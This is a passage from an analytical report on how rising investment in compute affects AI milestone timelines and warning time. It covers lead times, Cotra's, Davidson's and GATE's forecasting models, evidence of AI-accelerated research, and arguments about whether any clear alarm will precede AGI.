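Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have reached a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the added delays move the date to about 2035. Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large.

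In the illustrative example, a one-off doubling of the budget still saves 0.3 years with a two-year lead time, because the money arrives before the milestone and only the size of the final training run matters. If the money goes into a chip factory that takes four or five years to build, it saves no time. A delay matters more for faster spending growth. If spending starts to grow 6.3-fold a year only after two years, the saving falls from ten months to between three and four.

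The slowdown that Epoch AI had expected lead times to cause had not reached the leading laboratories by November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that was expected to slow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

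Builders have also beaten some of the expected lead times. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years, near the bottom of its earlier range for projects of that size. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction, so the time saved could be less than it looks.

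Laboratories can also hide a slowdown for a while by giving training a bigger share of the compute they already have. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing 5-fold a year for another year or two. A laboratory that used a tenth of its compute for training could increase training compute at most tenfold this way, which is worth a year in the example, and would then have no compute left for experiments.

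### Money that raises prices

The leading laboratories are increasing their budgets faster than chip companies are increasing supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If Anthropic's budget grows 4-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, its compute grows about 6-fold. It can sustain that rate only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. So a single laboratory may reach its milestone sooner by outbidding the others, but if they all bid more, the date depends on how fast factories can make chips.

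Higher prices have not used up most of the extra money so far, since chip performance per dollar has kept improving, though unevenly. It barely improved until the middle of 2024, by which time demand had already soared, and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Epoch AI attributes this pattern to the timing of new chips, though sellers in a shortage also have little reason to cut prices.

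Memory and electricity are in short supply, as well as chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a new memory factory takes years to build. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so data centre owners who want electricity sooner have to compete for what the grid can already deliver. If a laboratory in the example doubles its budget but prices rise 50%, it saves about six weeks instead of nearly four months.

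### Money that never reaches research

A company that spends heavily on data centres may use them to serve customers rather than for its own research. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, criticises Google for selling enormous amounts of computing power to Gemini's fiercest competitors on long contracts, with no prospect of getting it back for DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory. Part of Alphabet's capital expenditure therefore speeds up its rivals. The sales can still help Google's research, because the revenue can pay for the next data centre.

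DeepMind also had trouble that money could not easily fix. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (July 2026) reported that DeepMind's most powerful model in development was months behind schedule, and that half a dozen current and former employees linked the delays to poor morale.

Chip sales do not show how much computing power goes to research. In a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But Epoch AI's figures do not separate agents that work for customers from agents that help develop the next model.

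Some of the remaining work has to happen in order. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to produce each new model, spending nine months on experiments it can divide among teams and three on a training run it cannot shorten. If doubling the money halves the experiment time, each model takes seven and a half months, so progress is 1.6 times as fast. Even with unlimited money, each model would still take at least three months.

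Training runs have been getting longer, too. Epoch AI found that from 2018 faster chips multiplied training compute by 1.41 a year, larger numbers of chips by 1.69 and longer runs by 1.53, so longer runs supplied about a third of the growth. At that rate a three-month run would last two years within five years, so developers will have to stop lengthening them at some point. To keep compute growing as fast after that, they would have to multiply the number of chips they use by about 1.5 each year, on top of the increase they already planned.

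### AI as a researcher

All these limits rest on the assumption that people do the research. If AI can do it, the returns to money may change. The two laboratories with the most to say about this gave different accounts in late 2026.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. This is direct testimony that money can lift a model above the trend, but it doesn't separate the effect of more chips from that of better management. Google also gave this explanation in a safety report,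 where evidence that AI was speeding up its own development would have been unwelcome.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The share of code changes made mostly by AI had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but engineers still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

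The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff there for 11 weeks from August to October. They examined internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR reports its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

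Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

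METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is evidence against treating progress as strictly proportional to spending growth. But Anthropic may still have needed the spending, because its compute budget was growing 4-fold a year throughout and earlier budgets paid for the models that now help with research.

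For the illustrative milestone, AI researchers' effect on the value of extra money depends on what they need. If they double the speed of algorithmic progress whatever the budget, the milestone arrives in 2.1 years with growing budgets and 2.9 years with flat ones. Money then matters less, because freezing budgets delays the milestone by about ten months, compared with two years without the speedup.

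But AI agents that do research run on chips. By the OpenAI figures above, a company that doubles its chips without hiring anyone makes its algorithms about 24% more efficient. If agents did all the researchers' work, doubling the chips would also double the researchers, and algorithms would become about 93% more efficient. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more agents, which would find further improvements. So automation could raise the returns to spending considerably, and a company with more chips would pull ahead faster than it does today.

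It is disputed whether that loop could keep going without new chips. On the same figures, each doubling of efficiency adds enough agents to produce about 0.64 of another doubling, so the gains shrink with each round and eventually stop. With a slightly different estimate, they would not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic is more guarded about compute. In *When AI builds itself*, it says the trend leads to a system that can develop its own successor "given enough compute".

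Another objection, from a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, is that even a company with millions of automated researchers may struggle to divide a problem among them and recombine the results. In the earlier example of a laboratory that needs a year per model, faster researchers would shorten the nine months of experiments but not the three months of training. The doubling at Anthropic is too small to rule out such a limit.

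Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the OpenAI estimates, think the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best remedy. A laboratory could run a useful one by giving similar research teams the same AI tools but different amounts of compute, then comparing how much each team improved its algorithms.

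## Investment in AI timeline models

Every forecast of an AI milestone includes an assumption, stated or not, about how much developers will spend before reaching it. Three well-known models handle this differently. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report fixes a spending path in advance. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, spending speeds up at "wake-up", when AI becomes useful enough to impress investors. In Epoch AI's GATE (2025), a hypothetical planner chooses the best level of spending for the whole world.

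Spending has since grown faster than Cotra or Davidson assumed, but it is still a tiny fraction of what GATE's planner would choose. In Cotra's and Davidson's models, faster spending brings the milestone forward by about two years or less, while better algorithms, or AI that helps with research, bring it forward by six years or more. The spending rule has a larger effect on the earliest and latest plausible dates than on the median.

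### A path fixed in advance

In Cotra's report, the milestone arrives when the largest training run that developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, reaches the computation she thought a transformative AI would need. Three rules set the pace:

| | Rule | Growth, 2025–2050 (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years up to about $200 billion, then growing 3% a year | 2.4 |
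| Chip performance per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 3.0 |
| Algorithms | Efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | 3.0 |

The starting figure and its doubling time are the ones Hadshar compared with the superforecasters' estimates. Davidson describes the ceiling and the other two rules in the Open Philanthropy report. Together the rules multiply effective compute by about 250 million in 25 years. This simplified version leaves out uncertainty about the requirement and any limits on progress. Under it, a milestone in 2050, Cotra's median date, would need that much growth.

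The spending path is fixed in advance, so even if AI could do half of all office work by 2035, the largest training run that year would still cost $16 billion.

Cotra's forecast included the boom but not its speed. Her rule has spending grow by about a third each year, whereas Epoch AI puts recent growth in the cost of training leading models at 3.5-fold. If that continued from $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach her ceiling in 2029 instead of 2044. The table shows what happens to a milestone due in 2050 if the rules change from 2025 onwards:

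| Change to Cotra's rules | Arrival |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| Spending grows 3.5-fold a year up to $200 billion | 2049 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2037 |
| Both | 2035 |

The surge saves less than a year because spending stops at the same ceiling either way. By 2050 the budgets with and without the surge differ by a factor of only about 1.5. A ceiling of $1 trillion would save almost three more years. Faster algorithms matter much more, which is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 explanation of why Cotra's date was too late.

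These updated dates are probably still too late, because they leave out the extra algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025. They also understate the effect of investment, since some of that progress came from experiments that bigger budgets paid for.

### A jump when AI proves useful

Davidson's model repeats four steps until AI can do every cognitive task:

1. Multiply software quality, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
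2. Convert that into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms, is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 is enough for all of them.
3. If the share has passed 6%, switch spending to its faster, post-wake-up growth.
4. Work out how much the new research spending, and the AI now helping with research, improve chips and software. Then start again.

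The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if firms could profitably reorganize their work to use AI for it within a year of making that a priority. Davidson values 20% of tasks at roughly $10 trillion a year, so wake-up comes when AI could do about $3 trillion of work a year.

After wake-up, world spending on computation doubles about every three years. Developers also rapidly increase the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. Davidson says this share triples each year, but also gives its growth rate as 72%, which is nearer to doubling. Labour and equipment for chip research grow 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour for software research grows 25% instead of 20%. One training run can cost at most 1% of world output.

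He chose these rates by looking at earlier cases of sudden demand, including wartime munitions production and American defence and space research after the Second World War. The rates are educated guesses about how fast an industry can grow.

A developer can use extra money to raise its share of existing chips within a year or two, until the share reaches its limit. Extra money speeds up chip research more slowly, because progress depends on the total that companies have ever spent on it. Davidson estimates that each doubling of this total brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. But if growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year.

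The largest speed-up comes from AI itself. If AI did not help with research or enrich the economy, going from 20% of tasks to 100% would take about 12 years in the best-guess scenario. With AI's help it takes about five. The next table compares the resulting dates with those from Cotra's rules:

| FLOP needed, with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's rules | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
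| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

The true gap is larger than the table shows, because Davidson's milestone, AI that could automate every cognitive task, is harder than Cotra's. He attributes about six years of the difference to AI's effect on research and growth, and about two to faster growth in the share of world output spent on training. His list of the seven assumptions that most affect how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to 100% also leaves out spending growth.

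Davidson's forecast was close for the cost of the largest training runs, which has grown 3.5-fold a year, but much too low for spending across the whole industry. According to Vanguard, the largest American firms will spend about five times as much in 2026 as in 2023, whereas under his post-wake-up rule spending would only have doubled. Capital expenditure includes buildings and power as well as chips, but that cannot account for so large a gap. According to a June 2026 data note in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP.

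The claim that wake-up came at 6% of tasks is harder to check, because nobody can observe what share firms could automate if they tried. In 2023 Davidson put the share below 1%, based on estimates of the AI market's size. Spending took off the next year, so either the share rose more than sixfold in about a year or investors did not wait for it to reach 6%. The second seems more likely, since Zuckerberg justified Meta's early building by what AI might soon become. If so, models should tie wake-up to how close a milestone seems as well as to what AI can already do.

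The model may also overstate the effect of investment. Davidson notes that heavy demand for AI chips could raise their price but does not analyse by how much. In a discussion of *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critic argues that a rapid build-up would cause shortages of things that had never been scarce, and that owners of existing infrastructure would resist.

### A planner who chooses the budget

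In GATE, a planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary investment and AI, with no wake-up or fixed path. The AI money can go to computing hardware, chip research or software research. The planner chooses the amounts that give a typical household the most satisfaction over time, valuing consumption about 5% less for each year it is delayed. Epoch AI's documentation describes how the AI money turns into progress.

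Research spending improves chips and software according to the same formula:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (efficiency so far)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here θ is a constant that matches the formula to today's growth, φ measures how much harder each improvement makes the next, and λ measures the immediate effect of more money. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget raises the rate of progress by only 10%, and a hundredfold increase in the budget nearly doubles the rate.

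Buying hardware costs more when the planner hurries. With the default settings,

cost of a year's new hardware = value of the existing stock × [(1 + 2g)^4 − 1] ÷ 8

where g is the new hardware as a fraction of the existing stock. The penalty grows quickly:

| New hardware in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost, compared with the normal price |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times |
| 50% | almost 4 times |
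| 100% | 10 times |

The planner then divides computing power between training better AI and running AI workers. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. That share begins to rise only when training runs use almost five orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest run at the beginning of 2025, although letting AI think for longer can close about half of that gap. The share then rises steadily and reaches 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP.

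Finally, AI and human workers combine with ordinary capital to produce output. Tasks that only people can do limit output, because different kinds of work are complements in the model. Higher output gives the planner more to invest the following year.

GATE takes its figure for full automation from Cotra's report and its method of spreading automation over a range of compute from Davidson's, so it does not independently support those earlier models. Its investment decision is new. In the March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, almost $20 trillion a year, into AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025) gives the best investment for 2025 as $25 trillion. The planner invests this much before AI earns much because full automation is so valuable that reaching it sooner justifies the cost. In the model, even with modest returns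 to research, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

The five largest American spenders invested about $416 billion in 2025 by Vanguard's count, a sixtieth of GATE's figure. Analysts expect $1.1 trillion in 2027, which would still be less than a twentieth of it. Other companies and countries also invest in AI, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

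### Reading the $25 trillion gap

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their tasks would capture much of that value. On this view, the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners promised for their Stargate data centres is small, and people who call the boom a bubble are mistaking too little investment for too much. Potlogea and Ho do not push this argument far, and they say anyone using the result should weigh it against the harm AI could do.

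Companies may underinvest because they keep only part of the value they create. GATE has an optional setting for this, which makes research look less productive to the planner than it is. Setting it to 10 barely changed the planner's spending in 2025. This is only a partial test, because the setting doesn't change the apparent return on hardware, and a company that buys chips also expects to keep only part of the value they produce.

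A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, getting it a year sooner is worth up to $50 trillion to the world. Companies that together expected to keep a tenth of that, and saw a one-in-ten chance that their money would bring it a year sooner, would spend at most $500 billion. That is close to what the largest firms spent in 2025. The one-tenth share and the one-in-ten chance are made up, but neither seems unreasonable.

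Investors may also doubt that full automation is possible. Potlogea and Ho tested this by having the planner assume a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. Together with the research setting, this cut initial AI spending from 24% of world output to around 15%, which is still about $16 trillion. They mention other reasons for caution that GATE omits, including expected regulation, taxes on large AI profits, the unknown cost of robots for physical work, and investors' tendency to copy each other.

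The most convincing explanation is that GATE lacks a realistic limit on how fast AI hardware can be added. Suppose the world's existing AI hardware is worth $500 billion. By GATE's cost formula, spending another $500 billion would add 37% to the stock in a year, and spending $25 trillion would add 174%. The planner can always add hardware faster by spending more. Real companies often cannot, as Microsoft found in 2026 when its suppliers delivered late. Epoch AI's documentation bases GATE's adjustment time on chip factories that took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, but its later work gives lead times of four to five years at the leading edge.

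The planner also starts in 2025 unconstrained by any earlier commitments. Epoch AI says this is why the model's first years can look so different from the present, and it lists the enormous initial investment among the model's unrealistic predictions. The same default run has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The gap between modeled and actual investment is therefore weak evidence that companies spend too little. It is stronger evidence that the value of full automation is too large to be what limits spending today.

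Epoch AI published two reviews of GATE, which criticise it from different directions. In one, labelled a high-level summary and review, the reviewer recommends publication and praises the treatment of hardware and software, but regrets that the paper does not study taxes and subsidies on investment, which would be easy to add to the planner's problem. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, firms may invest too much in the hope of a monopoly. They also ignore the damage AI might do, such as a loss of control over weapons, so it is not obvious that the world underfunds AI research. The reviewer also calls GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, and doubts that the relationship between human and AI work will stay fixed, as the model requires.

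The other reviewer is Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on the paper. In *Comments from Ryan*, he argues that GATE makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring superhuman AI. AI much faster or better than human researchers might speed up research or chip factory construction in ways the model does not allow. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than Greenblatt's median. He also points out that GATE has no separate budget of computing power for research experiments, which he thinks already use more than training does. If he is right about superhuman AI, the payoff from AI is even larger than GATE assumes, and the gap in spending is harder to explain.

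Neither reviewer dwells on politics, but *On not feeling the AGI* argues that GATE is least useful where forecasters need it most, in a world where AI does not take off quickly, because it leaves out regulatory, legal and social friction. GATE has no way to include events like the November 2026 vote against data centres.

### A surge in the three-year example

The illustrative milestone from the previous section shows how much investors' response can change an arrival date. The milestone is three powers of ten away and arrives in three years, at a rate of one power of ten a year. Spending supplies 0.40 of that yearly power of ten.

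Suppose the first tenfold gain, at the end of the first year, impresses investors so much that they double the growth of spending to 0.80 powers of ten a year. Progress rises to 1.40 a year, and the remaining two powers of ten take 1.4 years:

1 + 2 ÷ 1.4 = 2.4 years

If the new money takes a year to become working chips, progress stays at its old rate for that year as well:

2 + 1 ÷ 1.4 = 2.7 years

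The investors' response brings the milestone forward by about seven months if their money takes effect at once, and by three to four months if it takes a year. If it takes two years, the response saves no time, because the milestone arrives just as the new chips do. Responding late has the same effect, so if investors wait for the second tenfold gain, the milestone also arrives in 2.7 years, even if their money takes effect at once.

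A modeller therefore needs to know how much investors spend, when they respond, and how long their money takes to affect AI progress. Davidson's model includes a delay before better chip designs reach production but leaves out most other delays. GATE makes rapid investment more expensive but doesn't delay its effects. Both models probably overstate how much a surge in investment would speed up milestones that are only a few years away.

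### Counting the surge twice

A forecaster who extends the recent trend in AI progress has already included a surge in investment. In the example, progress is one power of ten a year, and 0.40 of that comes from growing budgets. Someone who adds another 0.40 for the AI boom will forecast 2.1 years instead of three, counting the same growth twice. Only spending growth above the rate already in the trend should bring the date forward.

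A model that includes wake-up, the point at which investment surges, can easily count the same surge twice. This may happen if a modeller measures "normal" progress using data from 2023 to 2026 and then places wake-up in 2028. The modeller can avoid this by splitting the trend into spending, chips and algorithms, as Davidson does, and then deciding whether wake-up has already happened.

The opposite mistake is to forget that the trend relies on growth in spending that may not continue. In the example, the three-year forecast requires the training budget to reach 16 times today's level. If budgets stayed flat, the forecast would be five years. In Vanguard's consensus forecast, the largest firms' capital expenditure is roughly flat from 2027 to 2030.

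### Earlier dates, later dates and disappointment

Forecasters rarely know how much effective compute a milestone needs, so they give a range of dates. If investors respond when the milestone looks close, both the middle and the width of that range change, in ways that depend on the model.

Faster spending in Cotra's model moves early dates much more than late ones, which widens the range. A milestone due in 2035 would arrive in 2030, because the surge multiplies the budget while the milestone is still within reach. A milestone due in 2050 or 2070 would arrive less than a year sooner, since spending would have reached its ceiling by then anyway.

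Compared with Cotra's rules, Davidson's model brings the latest dates forward most, because a harder milestone leaves more time for partly capable AI to speed up research and enlarge the economy. Between the lowest and highest requirements in Davidson's comparison, the dates are 19 years apart under Cotra's rules and 12 years apart in his model.

Neither model allows for investors who lose confidence. In Cotra's, spending only rises, and in Davidson's, growth never returns to its old rate after wake-up. GATE has an optional setting for uncertainty, but it only lets investors become more optimistic. In Epoch AI's example, investors initially think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will automate everything. When AI passes the halfway mark, they drop the first possibility. The model always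 treats the most optimistic possibility as the true one, so investors may spend too little at first but are never disappointed.

Self-driving cars, fusion and the disappointment effect in Grossman and Shapiro's theory show why this matters. The next table returns to the illustrative milestone, with the forecaster unsure whether it needs two, three or five powers of ten. In the last column, investors cut the budget by two-thirds if the milestone has not arrived after three years, then hold it flat. American fusion funding fell by about two-thirds from its peak.

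| Powers of ten needed | Spending growth stays the same | Growth doubles after the first tenfold gain | Growth doubles, then a cut after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 3.0 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 | 5.0 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Earliest to latest | 3.0 years | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |

The two columns with a surge have the same median, 2.4 years, but very different ranges. If the milestone turns out to be hard, the cut more than cancels the surge, and the milestone arrives almost a year later than it would have without the surge.

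The size of the cut is a guess, and a real cut might be smaller. AI companies already have paying customers, which fusion laboratories lacked, so they could keep buying chips after giving up on a distant milestone. But they would probably use more of that computing power to serve customers and less for training.

### Treating money and progress as independent

Many forecasters handle uncertainty by drawing each input at random thousands of times and counting how often the milestone arrives by each date. The result depends on whether they draw the inputs separately. Suppose that spending is equally likely to add 0.2 or 0.6 powers of ten a year, and that chips and algorithms together are equally likely to add 0.4 or 0.8. The illustrative milestone then arrives as follows:

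| Relationship between spending and other progress | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both fast or both slow | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| One fast when the other is slow | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The average rate of progress is the same in every row. If good results attract money and poor ones drive it away, as the spending premise implies, a forecaster who treats the two as independent gives the fastest and slowest outcomes each half the probability they should have. But spending can also rise when progress gets harder. Chip companies spent more as each generation became harder to develop, which kept the pace of progress steady. If spending on an AI milestone follows that pattern, treating money and difficulty as independent makes the forecast range too wide.

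Davidson did build some of these links into the 10,000 simulations behind the published results. In the simulations, fast growth in investment in one area of AI usually comes with fast growth in others, and investment grows faster when the milestone needs less compute, since spending starts from a lower base. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks is 2043, with a 10% chance by 2030 and at least a 10% chance of 2100 or later. Davidson suspects that he made the links too strong, which would exaggerate the chances of very early and very late dates. There is little data for correcting them, since the AI boom is a single case and so far includes no long period of disappointing progress.

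## What rising investment does to warning time

People who have to prepare for a milestone care less about its date than about how much notice they will get. Warning time runs from a recognisable sign that the milestone is coming to the milestone itself, and a surge of investment can move both. It may bring the milestone sooner, but it may also give an earlier sign, because large data centres are hard to build in secret. A surge probably leaves less time for people who plan around an expected date, though people who track investment may get more notice than they do if the money goes into things that take years to build.

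The sign a government acts on matters as much as the date superintelligence arrives. In a 2023 account of Davidson's model, Astral Codex Ten gives about three years between AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. (The best-guess run described earlier takes about five.) AI far better than human professionals would follow 1 to 12 months later. On these figures, a government that starts preparing at the 20% mark has three or four years before superintelligence, and one that waits until AI can do every job has a year at most. The 20% mark is also hard to recognize. The post's author would have worried less about the three years if it had been clear that AI had not already reached it.

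### Why the time runs out early

In the earlier example of a single firm that raises its spending as it goes, the second half of the distance takes 2.9 years. At the opening budget, it would have taken five. The table shows how much time remains at several points, and what two kinds of forecaster would expect:

| Distance covered | Years left, assuming the opening speed | Years left, assuming the current speed | Years actually left |
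|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Half | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Three-quarters | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose that a regulator needs three years to write rules and bring them into force. Based on the firm's opening budget, the regulator expects the firm to finish in year 10 and plans to start in year 7. The firm finishes about a month before the planned start. A regulator who starts when the firm is halfway through the work has 2.9 years and is only about six weeks late, but firms rarely publish their progress.

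The same thing can happen with AI, where the warning sign may itself set off the investment surge. Suppose the model that excites investors after one year in the illustrative AI example also alarms the public. The public then has 1.4 years left instead of two, or 1.7 if the new money takes a year to become working chips. If the money takes two years, the public still has two years left.

### What outsiders can see

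Slow money is also the easiest to see. Soto and colleagues list the public American figures, including companies' quarterly reports of capital expenditure and the Census Bureau's measure of data-centre construction. Construction gives early notice of demand for computing because the building goes up before the computers go in. Most of a data centre's value is in the equipment, so they pair the construction series with national figures for investment in computers, although those include ordinary office machines. They also follow semiconductor production, because if spending rises while construction levels off, builders may be running short of supplies.

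Building permits and power contracts can appear even earlier, since a developer usually needs both before a large site can open. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and a leading-edge chip factory takes four or five, so someone who followed all these records could roughly estimate the maximum computing power that companies will have in two years, and could do so more reliably than they could predict the date of a milestone.

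But the records don't show how companies will use the computing power they are buying. In the AI example, a laboratory could save up to a year by moving chips from other work to training, without changing its capital expenditure. This surge would be the worst for warning time because it takes effect quickly and leaves almost no trace.

Spending also doesn't show how far away the milestone is. Investment surged in fusion in the 1970s and in self-driving cars in the 2010s, and anyone who took those surges to mean success was near would have been decades early for fusion and several years early for driverless taxis. Suppose again that investors rush into 20 goals and only five are close. Someone who prepares every time wastes the effort 15 times. Preparing is still worthwhile if being caught unprepared is more than four times as bad as making the effort to prepare. That could easily be true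 of an AI that people might lose control of, but it probably isn't true of fusion, because people could adapt to a new kind of power station after it opened. But people may stop listening to warnings after preparing unnecessarily several times, which is a good reason to start with the steps that take the least effort.

### Models that the public has not seen

Spending may be the better sign when companies keep their best work to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed people, some of whom have a reason to stress the danger because they want the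 companies to stop training new models. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

If the public sees each model six months after the laboratory has it, the alarming model in the example appears after 18 months instead of 12, and the warning falls from two years to 18 months. The warning stays at two years if the danger begins only when a company releases the dangerous model, because the alarm and the danger then both come six months later. But a model can also do harm from inside a laboratory. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

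Outsiders can also miss changes that happen in plain view. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 forum post, compares AI progress to a racing car that looks like the same blur to a spectator whether it is going 150 or 400 miles an hour.

### Whether anyone will agree that the time has come

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that no sign would ever settle whether artificial general intelligence was close. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence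 of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expects many signs of progress in AI but no clear alarm, because people can always explain an advance away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, researchers mostly learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Experts' forecasts are not much help either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and supervised the first one three years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered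 tentative answers. He allowed that a rise in funding might show that AGI was getting closer, but thought it would not show by how much.

One reader of the essay illustrated the problem with a 20-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, you should expect 20 more rolls before every roll, including the last, so even a correct forecast gives no warning. The die matches the case in Grossman and Shapiro's model where the hazard rate is constant and spending stays flat, so the budget gives no warning either.

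Most AI progress since 2017 has been fairly steady, unlike rolls of a die, because developers have improved AI by adding effective compute. Forecasters can at least measure that rate. Wright and Fermi were each waiting for an idea, or for proof that something was possible, whereas the planners of the Human Genome Project already had a method, and their 15-year forecast was off by only two years. But AI forecasters do not know how much compute is enough, or whether another idea is needed, and Yudkowsky's argument still applies to those unknowns.

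Katja Grace (2021), an AI researcher, disputes the comparison with fires. She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was also ringing, and people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. Grace thinks that people rarely get an alarm for any danger and usually don't need one. Evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others gradually join them. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it. Governments acted on the ozone layer in roughly this way, but many were slow to act on COVID-19 even when hospitals abroad were filling up.

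Events since then have supported Grace's view about embarrassment and Yudkowsky's view about agreement. Yudkowsky expected that people might not feel able to say that AGI was ten years away until very near the end. By 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was that AGI was about two years away, and the heads of the largest laboratories were openly discussing limits on the pace of development. If AGI does arrive that soon, Yudkowsky would be right about this too. But even inside those laboratories, according to Mills, some people believe that the control problem is fixable and others want training to stop.

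### Whether financial markets give warning

Investors lose money if they misjudge the future, so their prices might reveal a milestone that experts will not agree on. In January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued that the place to look was the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. They used a standard rule:

r = ρ + σg

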